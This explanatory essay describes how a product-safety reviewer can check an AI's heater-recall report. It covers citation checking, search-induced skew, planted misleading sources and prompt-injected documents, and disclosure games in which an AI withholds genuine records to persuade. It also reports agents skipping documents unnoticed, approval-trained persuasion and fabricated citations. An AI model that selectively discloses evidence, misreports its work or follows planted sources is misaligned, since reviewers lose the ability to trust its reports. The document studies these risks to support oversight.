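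The largest model in this study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and the test works only on claims that contain a number. A model can't have memorised private repair records, so the greater danger there is that it relies on a general belief, such as an assumption about where cords usually fail.

To test for this, the manufacturer could adapt the experiment by changing "cord" to "switch" in all 600 overheating records and having the AI produce its recommendation again. If the AI still named the cord as the cause, its conclusion did not come from those records. Changing one record at a time would show very little, because the other 599 would still point to the cord. Abbas and colleagues met the same difficulty with methods that delete a single passage and measure the effect. A causal definition of faithfulness therefore fits a single citation poorly when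 the evidence is plentiful, because no one record made a difference to the conclusion, even if the 600 together produced it.

### Documents the agent never opened

An agent can't have relied on a document whose text never reached it, and a log of its actions can show whether the text did, without any experiment. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) examined logs from agents that used a geochemistry simulator to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. Each simulation produced a report. The agent could also have the simulator write chosen values to a separate file, with more digits than in the report.

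When the researchers saved the report as a file and gave the agent only a table of contents, three GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it unopened in about a tenth of runs. The GPT models usually answered from the file they had defined themselves. That file generally held the same result, but using it still led to errors. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated the longer number to 2.750, which was one of the wrong options.

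When the researchers replayed the same simulations to isolate the effect, GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report pasted into its input and 61.8% with the table of contents. Telling the agents to answer from the report almost stopped them from skipping it, while telling them to round correctly did not help. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in about four out of ten runs with no net loss of accuracy, so nobody would have discovered the habit from its scores.

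The heater AI could do something similar if it compiled a table of causes early on, wrote its report from the table, and cited the repair records behind it. The reviewer would need to know whether the table was accurate, and opening the cited records would test only a few of its rows. A log would at least show which records the AI had opened and when.

Even so, an agent can open a document and reach its verdict without relying on it. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had small models judge biomedical claims and cite evidence. They ran each task with correct search scores and again with scores that faulty chips had corrupted. On a claim about the death of neurons, Gemma 3 4B cited sentences on different topics in the two runs. Neither sentence supported the claim, yet the model reached the correct verdict both times, so the verdict evidently didn't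 depend on which of the two it read. The change in citations was stable for only two claims, so this example can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Extracting quotations before writing

If a system writes its answer first and looks for sources afterwards, its citations are unfaithful by design, as Wallat and colleagues point out. One remedy is to reverse the order:

1. The AI searches the records for relevant passages and copies them out word for word, with the number of each record.
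2. Ordinary software looks up each passage in its record and rejects any that do not match.
3. The AI writes the report from these passages alone and attaches to each sentence the passages it used.

*ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a question-answering system for research, uses instructions suited to the first step. They tell the model never to paraphrase, to include complete sentences for context, and to return nothing for a document that doesn't address the question. The software check is necessary because models' quotations often differ from the source by a few tokens, according to *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026). That paper also tests a stricter method that allows the model to output only exact text from the source.

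This procedure guarantees that every quotation exists and is where the report places it, and it saves the reviewer from searching a long document for the relevant line. But an exact quotation can still mislead by losing its context, as happened with a few of the copied snippets that Hirsch and colleagues checked. For example, "Cord overheated" might come from a note that reads "customer says cord overheated, could not reproduce". A genuine quotation can also support only part of the claim, as the clinical test showed.

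The order of work also doesn't prove that the AI relied on the quotations. It may have decided on a recall before it started extracting, then copied out the passages that supported that decision. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) partly addresses this by instructing the model to extract every passage for or against a given claim, though someone would have to check that the model had done so. The model could also ignore the passages when writing and use its memory. Extraction makes this easier to test, because the manufacturer could edit the forty extracted passages and repeat only the final step, instead of editing a million records.

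Some claims, such as the count of 600 overheating cases, have no suitable quotation. The closest thing to a citation is a list of the 600 record numbers. Software can count the list, and the reviewer can open a few of the records to see whether they describe overheating, but the list can't show how many cases the AI missed.

### Checking citations with another AI

A long report may contain several hundred citations, more than a busy reviewer will open, so it makes sense to have a second model check them. The studies of correctness described above already rely on models as judges. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight such judges on a deliberately difficult set, in which only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of approved citations that supported their claims with the share of supporting citations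 that the judge approved. The judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The differences between them were within the margin of error, so there was no clear benefit from paying for a stronger model.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on a wider range of errors. They introduced one flaw into each sample of deep research agents' work, such as a missing piece of evidence or a misread search result, and two people confirmed that the flaw was there. A judge then scored the original and the flawed version separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score.

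The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of flaws in reasoning, 54.5% of flaws in the use of tools and 47.5% of flaws in the final reports. A tie counted as a failure, so a judge that detected no flaws and gave both versions the same mark would score zero rather than 50%. Still, the best judge failed to mark down about half of the flawed reports. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later models may do better.

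Judges did much better when they assessed one small piece at a time. On final reports, GPT-5.4's score rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. Citations suit this approach because a checker needs only the sentence and its source. Assessing the whole report worked better for a few problems that no single passage reveals, such as drifting off topic.

The manufacturer could test its own checker the same way, by planting fifty false citations in a draft report, each pointing to a real record that doesn't support the sentence, and counting how many the checker catches. If it catches thirty, the reviewer should expect it to miss a substantial share of similar errors in the real report. Even a perfect checker of this kind would miss post-rationalised citations, because their sources do support the claims.

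## How does an AI's own search skew the evidence it reports?

The heater report could mislead even if every citation in it is correct and faithful, because of how the AI found its records. Suppose 900 of the million records describe heat damage, of which 600 blame the cord and 300 blame an extension lead. The AI searches for "overheating", opens a few of the top results and happens to read about scorched cords. It then searches for "scorched cord", opens more records, and stops after forty because thirty-eight of them blame the cord. The head of product safety reads the report and never learns that a third of the heat-damage records blame an extension lead.

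An AI's search can produce *selective evidence*, which is true evidence chosen, deliberately or accidentally, so that it supports a different conclusion than the whole evidence base does. An advocate might choose evidence this way to persuade, but an AI can do it without anyone meaning to mislead, because each early finding influences what it searches for next, which results it opens and when it stops. An AI that summarises every record, then summarises the summaries, avoids this problem but loses details at each layer.

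### How early findings steer a search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models on invented collections of 19 to 29 very short documents, some supporting a right answer and some a wrong one. They swapped the order of two documents on the first page of search results. Nine of the models adopted the wrong answer clearly more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points, when the document supporting it came first. When the models received all the evidence in full, without searching, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching, because the agents that searched were also limited to three tool calls.

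In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points, mainly because its searches often returned no evidence against the suggestion. In the 66 runs where it opened such evidence, it never adopted the wrong answer. MiniMax M2.5 opened the opposing evidence in most runs, but still adopted the suggestion in 45% of them. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised one model's accuracy by 30 points and lowered MiniMax's by 10.5. A manager who writes "we suspect the cord" in the AI's instructions could therefore skew the search, and a general instruction to be sceptical might not correct this.

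How much an agent's early choice of direction matters depends on the question. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified failed research runs by the earliest error from which the agent could not recover. The early choice of direction caused about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a test whose answers are hard to find, but only about 6% on another test, GAIA. Diagnosing a heater fault seems closer to BrowseComp, since several explanations are plausible at the start.

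Their remedy, HypoSearch, lists up to five hypotheses, searches each one separately and compares the evidence before answering. It raised the score of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 46.7% to 60.0% on a small version of BrowseComp. However, running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer scored 58.3%. All the scores on this test are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that it had 60 questions and that HypoSearch answered one more correctly. HypoSearch had a clearer advantage in efficiency, using about 29% fewer tool calls than five full searches.

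### Estimating what all the documents support

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, treat the documents that an agent opens as a sample, though not a random one. The *candidate pool* is the set of documents fixed in advance as available for answering the question. Each document has a score Y between −1 and 1, depending on which side it supports and how strongly. The average for a pool of N documents is

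θ* = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N.

The *Opened Mean* is the same average over only the documents the agent read. If a heater record scores 1 for listing the cord as the cause and −1 for listing an extension lead, the average over a pool of 600 cord records and 300 extension-lead records is (600 − 300)/900, or about 0.33. If the agent read 38 of the cord records and 2 of the extension-lead records, the Opened Mean is (38 − 2)/40, or 0.9.

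Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), estimates the pool's average from a search that opened only part of it. It first predicts a score for every document, using features known before the search. Each document the agent opens then reveals an error in one prediction, and CESS uses these errors to correct the predicted average:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

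- m̄ is the average predicted score of all N documents.
- K is the maximum number of rounds, and the sum covers the rounds that took place.
- Yₜ and mₜ are the actual and predicted scores of the document opened in round t.
- pₜ is the probability that the search would choose that document in that round.
- sₜ is the probability that the search would get as far as round t.

The less often the search turns up a document, the more that document's error counts when it does appear. Dividing by sₜ likewise gives extra weight to late rounds, which many searches never reach.

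Suppose the predictions for the 900 heater records average 0.2 and the search has one round. The AI opens a record with a predicted score of 0.5 and an actual score of 1, so the error is 0.5. If the AI was five times as likely as a random draw to choose this record, the formula divides the error by five, and the estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the AI was only half as likely to choose it, the error doubles and the estimate is 1.2, which is off the scale.

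Xiao and colleagues prove that the estimate, averaged over all the searches that might have happened, equals the pool's average. This holds even if the predictions are poor, provided that the probabilities are right and that the search could have chosen any document and reached any round. But the estimate from a single short search can be far off, as the 1.2 was. CESS therefore applies only part of the correction, about 55% in the main experiment, and keeps the result between −1 and 1. This makes the estimates steadier, but they are no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

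### How well the correction works

The main experiment used 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, each with a pool of about 16 studies on average (3,169 in total). Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each searched every pool three times: with the studies in their original order, with supporting studies first, and with opposing studies first. This made 1,200 searches of four rounds each.

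The researchers also tested a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debatable claims with documents for and against. They ran 216 searches and based the main comparison on the first two documents the agent selected in each search. In the table, "error" is the average distance from the pool's true average, and "order effect" is how far the estimate moved between the two opposite orders.

| Method | Error, reviews | Order effect, reviews | Error, public agent | Order effect, public agent |
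|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On the reviews, CESS reduced the error of the Opened Mean by 9.2% and the order effect by 39.4%. The full correction did slightly worse than no correction, probably because four documents give too noisy a result.

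For the public agent, the reductions were 60.1% and 87.2%. But the predictions alone, which ignored everything the agent had read, achieved nearly all of the reduction in error. In a longer test of up to ten rounds on such claims, a cruder method that moved the Opened Mean three-quarters of the way towards the average from other questions had an error of 0.243, against 0.310 for CESS, though its order effect was larger. The experiments therefore give better evidence that an agent's search skews what it reports than that CESS corrects the skew. On the debatable claims, just reversing the order of the documents moved the Opened Mean by more than a quarter of the scale.

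### Records that the search cannot reach

If a search could never have chosen certain documents, reweighting can't make up for them, so CESS gives a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose 180 of the 900 heater records are handwritten notes that the search tool can't read, which makes the unreachable share, ρ, 0.2, and the other 720 records average 0.5. If all 180 notes point to the cord, the average for the whole pool is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If they all point to an extension lead, it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2. The true average must lie between 0.2 and 0.6.

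On a scale from −1 to 1, the width of this range is always 2ρ, or twice the share of records the tool couldn't read. If the tool couldn't read 40% of the records and the rest still averaged 0.5, the range would run from −0.1 to 0.7, and the reviewer could no longer tell which cause was more common. In one of the researchers' simulations, the search could reach only 3.6% of documents on average. The ranges always contained the true value, but their average width must have been about 1.93 out of a possible 2.

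The method needs a pool fixed in advance and a record of the probability of every choice. Searches of the open web rarely provide either, because nobody can list every page that bears on a question, and an ordinary search engine returns its top results without giving the probability that it would have returned any other page. To test the public agent, Xiao and colleagues had to replace its search tool with one that drew from a fixed set of documents.

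The manufacturer is better placed because it has a complete list of its own records. It could build a search tool that chooses among them at random with known weights. But the tool's pool can't be all million records, since the 900 about heat damage would hardly affect the average. Someone must first find those 900, and the pool will lack any that this search misses. Once it has the pool, the company could also take a simple random sample, which gives every record in it the same chance of being chosen and needs no correction for selection.

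### Why correcting an estimate does not measure the skew

Suppose the AI searches the heater records twice, once with cord records ranked first and once with extension-lead records ranked first. The Opened Mean, the average of what the AI read, is 0.9 in the first search and 0.1 in the second. A perfect correction would turn both into 0.33, so the corrected estimates would be the same even though the ranking had changed the Opened Mean by 0.8.

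Xiao and colleagues prove this in general. If a method gives the pool's average in expectation under any search policy, the expected difference between its estimates under two policies is zero, so the method can't be used to measure how much changing the policy changed what the agent read. Comparing 0.9 with 0.33 shows that the records opened in that search were unrepresentative, but not whether the cause was the ranking, the AI's choices, an early stop or chance.

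Finding the cause of the skew takes an experiment. The researchers ran 4,800 searches in which either the agent or a uniform random draw chose the documents, and the search ended either when the agent decided or after ten rounds. The effect of the agent's choices was moderately repeatable from run to run, but the effect of its decisions about when to stop was hardly repeatable. Differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly (0.27 and 0.24) with the measured effect of the agent's choices. The manufacturer could run a smaller version of the experiment by repeating its search with the ranking reversed, or with a fixed number of rounds, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

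### Search logs as part of a justification

Even without probabilities, a record of the search shows the reviewer how the AI gathered its evidence, which citations can't. Systematic reviewers already publish such records. In *PRISMA-S*, Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) list 16 items to report, including every search exactly as run, the date of the last search, any limits applied and the number of records found in each source. They warn that readers who can't see how reviewers gathered the studies may suspect bias. Even among reviews with a librarian as co-author, only 64% had reproducible searches in one study they cite.

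An AI system can keep a fuller log automatically. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes storing each query, any rewrites, the items returned with their scores, the time, and which evidence the system used or ignored. In the heater case, the log would show that no query mentioned extension leads and that the AI stopped after forty records. The head of product safety could then ask for the missing search, which would take minutes.

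A long list of queries can make a search look broader than it was. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that different queries on a topic often lead to the same few pages that anyone can edit. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. The number of distinct sources is therefore a better measure of breadth than the number of searches.

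Readers can also learn little from logs about how the evidence led to the conclusion, as *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues changed one relevant detail about the user and compared the resulting pairs of runs. In some pairs, the search requests did not lean overall towards either version of the detail. The final recommendations could be compared in 28 of these pairs, and in 27 they differed in the direction of the change. The head of product safety could therefore find the logs for "management wants a recall" and "management wants to avoid a recall" equally balanced, and still receive opposite recommendations.

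### Planted and misleading sources

A search can also pick up false documents. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) created documents that supported a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and placed them among the sources available to two open research agents, each run on three models. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% did when one was available. Adding more raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three.

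All three models could recognise these documents as misleading. They were among the five models that checked the documents beforehand, and the researchers kept only the documents that all five judged false. Yet the three models adopted the false conclusions when they came across the documents during a long task. Documents that looked like academic papers had more effect (61.0%) than social media posts (37.5%).

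The timing of the false document affected the rate most. The rate was 40.5% when the document arrived before the research began and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report, when the agent had no searches left to find evidence against it. The document's position in the search results changed the rate by less than two percentage points. This differs from what Xiao and Yu found, perhaps because their agents could open so few documents.

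Zhu and colleagues tried telling one of the agents to verify its evidence, having a second agent check the finished report, and doing both. The rate was 60% to 76% with no defence, depending on the model, and 15% to 62% with both defences. The checking agent searched the same sources, so it could find the false document again and accept it as true.

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose filtering out unreliable sources before writing the summary. To judge a source, a model drafts a summary from other sources, splits it into claims and notes whether each source supports or contradicts each claim. The source gains credit when its stance on a claim matches another source's stance on the same claim, and loses credit when its stance matches the other source's stance on a different claim, because such matches can only be coincidence. A source that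 supports everything gains and loses equally, so it scores about zero. If half the claims are true and two independent sources each support 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, their stances match 82% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different claims, so each scores 0.32 (0.82 − 0.50). The system drops sources that score below 0.06 and writes the summary from the rest.

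The researchers tested this on questions with seven sources, two of which gave wrong answers. One of those two also contained instructions meant to manipulate the model. On one set of questions, accuracy was 25.1% with an ordinary summary, 38.6% when keeping only the claims that most sources supported, and 72.3% with the researchers' method. But the researchers made the reliable sources by paraphrasing a single reference answer, so these agreed more closely than separate real sources would. The theory also assumes that sources make their errors independently, so ten customers who repeated the same false rumour would be treated as corroborating one another.

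The filter can only compare documents that the search has returned. If the AI applied it to the forty heater records, the thirty-eight that list the cord as the cause would support one another, and the AI might discard as unreliable the two that mention an extension lead.

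## What can a reader infer from evidence chosen to persuade?

An AI's search can skew the evidence on the heater even if the AI doesn't favor any outcome. Now suppose the AI wants the head of product safety to approve a recall, whatever the records show. It can't forge records, because the reviewer could open any record it cites, but it can leave out as many as it likes. Gao (2023) notes in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* that it is easier to verify that submitted data are real than that they are complete.

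Economists study this situation with *disclosure games*. A sender holds evidence, chooses what to show, and wants the receiver to take a particular action. The receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it when interpreting the evidence.

### Why silence can give a sender away

In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom showed in separate papers that a sender in such a game may be unable to hide anything. Suppose the heater has a danger score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The AI knows the score and can either prove it or say nothing. The company will recall more production batches if the reviewer expects a higher score, and the AI's goal is to have as many recalled as possible.

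1. If the AI always said nothing, the reviewer would expect the average score, 3. An AI that knew the score was 4 or 5 would do better to prove it.
2. Silence would then mean a score of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so an AI with a 3 would prove it too.
3. Silence would then mean 1 or 2, which average 1.5, so an AI with a 2 would also prove it.
4. Silence can now only mean 1.

Economists call this *unravelling*. The reviewer ends up knowing the score in every case, without any rule that requires the AI to disclose it.

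The argument works only if the reviewer responds to every small difference in the score. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows that if the reviewer is only deciding whether to recall the heater, strong and weak cases can remain indistinguishable. Suppose the reviewer orders a recall whenever the expected score is at least 3.5, and the AI proves only that the score is "at least 2". Scores from 2 to 5 average 3.5, so the reviewer orders the recall, even when the true score is 2 or 3. An AI that could prove a score of 5 has no reason to do so, because it gets the recall anyway. Full disclosure is another possible outcome of such games, and the best one for the receiver (here, the reviewer), according to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026). The reviewer could aim for it by treating every vague claim as the lowest score it allows,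 so that "at least 2" counts as 2.

Dye (1985) found a more basic problem, which is that the sender may have no evidence to show. Return to the reviewer who can recall any number of batches, and suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI never learned the score. It has no way to prove its ignorance. If an AI with a 1 or a 2 says nothing and an AI with a higher score proves it, the expected score after silence is

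(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7 ≈ 2.6,

where 0.5 is the chance that the AI knows nothing and 0.2 is the chance that it is hiding a 1 or a 2. An AI with a low score does better with 2.6 than with the truth, so the unravelling stops there. An AI that really knows nothing does worse, because an unsuspicious reviewer would have assumed 3.

### Imitating the records of a defective product

Gao extends Dye's problem to large collections. The sender can drop any records, and the receiver doesn't know how many the sender started with. Gao finds that the sender does best by dropping records until the rest look like the complete dataset from a case that suits it better. An AI that wants a recall would drop records until the rest look like the complete dataset from a defective heater.

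Suppose the figures for the heater are now different, and 6% of records describe the failure if the heater is defective and 2% if it is sound. The heater is sound, and the AI has 1,000,000 records, of which 20,000 describe the failure. It gives the reviewer all 20,000 and 313,333 of the others. All 333,333 records are genuine, and 6% of them describe the failure, the same share as if the heater were defective.

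The AI can't show more than this because it has run out of failure reports. In general, the amount of data that a sender needs depends on the kind of record that is scarcest relative to the case it wants to imitate. Gao calls the ratio the *distinguishability factor*:

r = the largest value, over all kinds of record, of (share in the imitated case) / (share in the true case).

The ratio is 6/2 = 3 for failure reports and 94/98, or about 0.96, for all other records. The larger ratio is 3, so the AI needs three times as many records as an honest sender to present the same dataset.

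The factor is very different if the AI's goal is to keep a defective heater on sale. It must then make 6% look like 2%, so the records it runs short of are the harmless ones, and the ratio for those is 98/94, or about 1.04.

| | Sound heater, AI wants a recall | Defective heater, AI wants no recall |
|---|---|---|
| Failure reports held | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Other records held | 980,000 | 940,000 |
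| Failure reports shown | 20,000 | 19,184 |
| Other records shown | 313,333 | 940,000 |
| Share of all records dropped | 67% | 4% |

Inventing a defect requires hiding two thirds of the collection, while concealing one requires hiding only about one record in 25. A reviewer who knew only that there were "about a million" records would notice the larger gap but could easily miss the smaller one.

A reader can't tell whether records were left out by studying the ones shown, because their proportions are exactly those of an honest dataset. Gao points out that the reader needs some prior idea of how much data the sender should have.

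An AI that shows only a few records can mislead even more easily. Suppose it presents ten failure reports and nothing else. In a random sample, each failure report would be three times as likely if the heater were defective, so ten in a row would multiply the odds of a defect by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A reviewer who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 and treated the reports as a random sample would end at about 59 to 1. But a million records contain 20,000 such reports if the heater is sound and 60,000 if it is defective. The AI could find ten in either case, so the ten reports should leave the odds at 1 to 1,000.

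*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this result. If a sender can show only a fixed number of items from a growing pool, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's action eventually falls to zero.

### What it is worth to know the total

A reviewer who knows that the collection holds 1,000,000 records can see that two thirds of them are missing from the AI's 333,333. An AI that wanted a recall would have shown every failure report it had, so the missing records presumably contain none. The reviewer can therefore infer, without opening the missing records, that the true rate is 20,000 in 1,000,000, or 2%. Gao shows that all attempts to mislead fail in this way when the receiver knows how much data the sender has. If the receiver is slightly unsure of the amount, the outcome is still close to full disclosure.

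Greater uncertainty about the size of the collection can make even genuine records useless to the reviewer. Suppose the heater is as likely to be defective as sound, and the collection is as likely to hold 333,333 records as 1,000,000. The reviewer receives 333,333 records with a failure rate of 6%. They could be the complete records of a defective heater, or a selection from a million records of a sound one. They could not come from a million records of a defective heater, because the AI would then show them all. The two remaining possibilities are equally likely, so the probability of a defect is still 50%.

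If the reviewer thought there was only a 10% chance of the larger collection, the same records would raise the probability of a defect to 90%. If the chance were 75%, they would lower it to 25%. This agrees with Gao's general result that receivers who expect the sender to have more data are more sceptical of whatever it shows. This scepticism hurts honest senders with little data, because the receiver doubts them even though they show everything.

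More detailed records also make imitation harder. Suppose the 6% for a defective heater consists of 5% where the cord fails at its entry point and 1% where it fails elsewhere, and the 2% for a sound heater consists of 0.5% and 1.5% respectively. The distinguishability factor then rises from 3 to 5/0.5 = 10, so an AI with a million records of a sound heater could pass off at most 100,000 of them as records of a defective one.

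The total has to come from a source other than the AI, and the manufacturer can get it by counting the rows in its own database. Even then, the AI might explain the gap by saying it had excluded 666,667 records as duplicates or irrelevant. Gao notes that senders have wide discretion over which observations to admit, even where the law requires disclosure. The reviewer would therefore have to examine the exclusion rule as well as the count.

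### A sender that can only choose where to start

Gao's sender can drop any record, but the sender in Jiang's *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2022) can only leave out the beginning of a sequence. Jiang's example is a new hedge fund, which trades with its own money for a while before it seeks outside investors. The manager can hide the early weeks by misreporting when trading began, but can't remove a bad week from the middle.

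Suppose a fund's weekly returns were low, high, low, high, high. In Jiang's model, the face value of a record depends only on how many more high weeks than low weeks it contains. That difference is two for both the last two weeks and the last four, but only one for the full record. Jiang proves that the manager will show at least the last four weeks, even though the last two contain no bad news. A fund with a shorter history couldn't produce four weeks, so investors trust the longer record more, even with a low week in it.

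The manufacturer could impose a similar limit by requiring the AI to base its case on an unbroken run of records ending today. The AI could choose the starting date but couldn't leave out harmless records after that date. If failures are scattered evenly through the records of a sound heater, every long run will have a failure rate of about 2%. The AI could mislead more easily if failures came in clusters, because it could start the run just before a bad month.

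### Whether an AI has a motive to persuade

These models assume that the sender wants the same action whatever the truth is, and that the receiver knows which action. Either assumption may be false for an AI, and a false one can mislead the reviewer. The reviewer reasoned that an AI that wanted a recall would have shown any failures, and so inferred that the 666,667 missing records contained none. If the AI had stopped its search early, the missing records could contain any number of failures, and the estimate of 2% would have no basis. If the AI secretly wanted to avoid a recall, the missing records might be mostly failures.

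People don't always show the evidence that best supports their case. In a laboratory experiment, Farina and colleagues found a minority of senders whom they call "deception averse". When the truth favoured their case, these senders showed their most favourable evidence, but when it didn't, they held back favourable items that would have misled the receiver.

An AI's instructions can give it a motive to persuade. *PseudoBench* (2026) tested seven research agents on 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as the claim that a perpetual motion machine is possible. Six agents used GPT-5.4 and one used Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers gave each agent a claim with some supposed evidence and asked for a complete research paper supporting the claim. The agents openly refused at most 4% of the tasks. They produced a paper that abandoned or rejected the claim in 1.5% to 13.4% of the remaining cases. The agents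 averaged between 3.5 and 14 minutes per paper.

The researchers also report a "resistance" score, which was 27.4% for the best agent. The score is 100 minus the average of three marks, for the paper's quality, its loyalty to the claim and its persuasiveness, so it isn't the share of claims that the agent resisted. An agent that wrote a flawless paper debunking the claim would score only about 67%, because it would get full marks for quality.

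When the researchers gave one agent, Codex, a neutral instruction instead of asking it to support the claim, the share of papers that rejected the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%. Much of the apparent motive therefore came from the request. But about half of the papers still did not clearly reject the claim, although the researchers had chosen claims outside legitimate scientific debate. Arguing for a recall is much more reasonable, so an AI told to "make the case for a recall" would probably comply.

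*PseudoBench* doesn't measure selective disclosure specifically, because the agents were free to make things up. Between 3.9% and 18.0% of their external citations appeared to be invented. An agent limited to genuine records might have produced weaker papers.

Training could also give an AI a motive to persuade. *PseudoBench* cites earlier work that links models' tendency to agree with users to training that rewards human approval. If the manufacturer rewarded its AI during training when reviewers accepted the AI's recommendations, it would be rewarding persuasion, and the AI would come to resemble the sender in these games.

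### How sceptical readers are

The theory also holds only if receivers discount the evidence by the right amount. Farina and colleagues tested this with people. A sender saw a pool of signals about an unknown state and could show a receiver one signal in some versions of the game and up to three in others. The receiver tried to guess the state, and the sender wanted the guess to be high. Everyone knew the size of the pool, which was 10, 50, or no more than the number of signals the sender could show.

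Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, which shows that they understood the problem, but their guesses were too high in every version. Their errors were similar in size whether the sender hid evidence outright or picked the best items from a large pool. Picking did more damage overall because senders did it far more often. Receivers knew the total, so knowing it isn't enough to protect a reviewer who reasons incorrectly about what is missing.

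Farina and colleagues also consider a rule that would force senders to show the maximum number of items. They conclude that the rule would achieve little when the pool is large, because senders already fill their quota with favourable evidence. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer would gain little by requiring the AI to quote at least forty records.

In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, receivers didn't become more sceptical when the number of attributes a sender could disclose rose from one to two. Senders had expected more scepticism, so they disclosed more unfavourable information.

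If a company uses a second AI to review the evidence, that AI may also be misled. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, tested 14 models on social media posts about six news events. The posts drew on true information, but other AI systems had selected and arranged it to suggest a false or unverified rumour. On average, the commercial models accepted the rumour in 74.4% of cases and the open models in 70.6%.

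Most of these models were small or already old. Claude 4.5 Haiku did best, accepting 42.4% of the rumours, while the much older Claude 3 Haiku accepted 91.5%. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the rate fell from 85.5% for the smallest model to 65.9% for the largest. But some open models trained for step-by-step reasoning did worse than open models of similar size without that training. Some of the unverified rumours may have been true, so the rates may overstate how often the models believed something false. The AI systems had also reworded the information they selected, so selection alone may be less effective.

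In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, which no post had said. A heater report could lead a reader into the same kind of error by stating that the factory changed its cord supplier in March and that complaints rose in April. Even if both statements were true, the reader could be wrong to conclude that the new cords caused the complaints.

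*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 1,090 rumours. Twelve of 14 models accepted more than 65% of them. Acceptance stayed above 50% both when the researchers took a majority vote among five readings by the same model and when they had another model review those readings and the posts. All the readings were based on the same selected posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

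The researchers then built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim, and warns the model if none does. This raised the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points on a mixture of rumours and non-rumours. Most of the claims were about simple facts, such as the number of hostages in a siege, which one post could establish. The case for a recall depends instead on how often the cord fails across the whole collection, which no single repair record could establish. A monitor of this kind would therefore flag an honest recommendation as readily as a dishonest one.

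## What can a random sample show about the records nobody read?

When an AI chooses which records to show, the head of product safety has to guess what it left out. A random sample lets them check some of the unread records directly. If ordinary software picks 1,500 records from the company's database, giving each the same chance, the AI's search and motives don't affect which ones are picked. At a minute per record, reading them takes 25 hours, which fits within the two-week deadline.

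Lawyers have worked out much of the practical detail. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents on request, sometimes from collections of millions. *Technology-assisted review* (TAR) is the use of software to decide which documents are relevant. Three ratios describe how well such a review went:

- *Review recall* = relevant records found / all relevant records
- *Review precision* = relevant records found / all records marked relevant
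- *Elusion rate* = relevant records among those set aside / all records set aside

Suppose the AI has read all million heater records and marked 70,000 as describing the failure. The reviewer knows from checking that 80% of these do describe it, so the AI has found 56,000 relevant records. To estimate how many it missed, the reviewer draws 1,500 of the other 930,000 at random and finds 6 that describe the failure.

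- Elusion rate = 6 / 1,500 = 0.4%
- Missed records ≈ 0.004 × 930,000 = 3,720
- Recall ≈ 56,000 / (56,000 + 3,720) ≈ 94%

Another sample might have contained 3 such records, or 10. Statisticians therefore give a 95% range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. Here the range is about 1,400 to 8,100 missed records, which puts recall between roughly 87% and 98%. The recall figures assume that precision is exactly 80%. If the reviewer had estimated precision from 1,500 of the marked records, the estimate could be off by about two percentage points, which would change the recall estimate by less than half a point.

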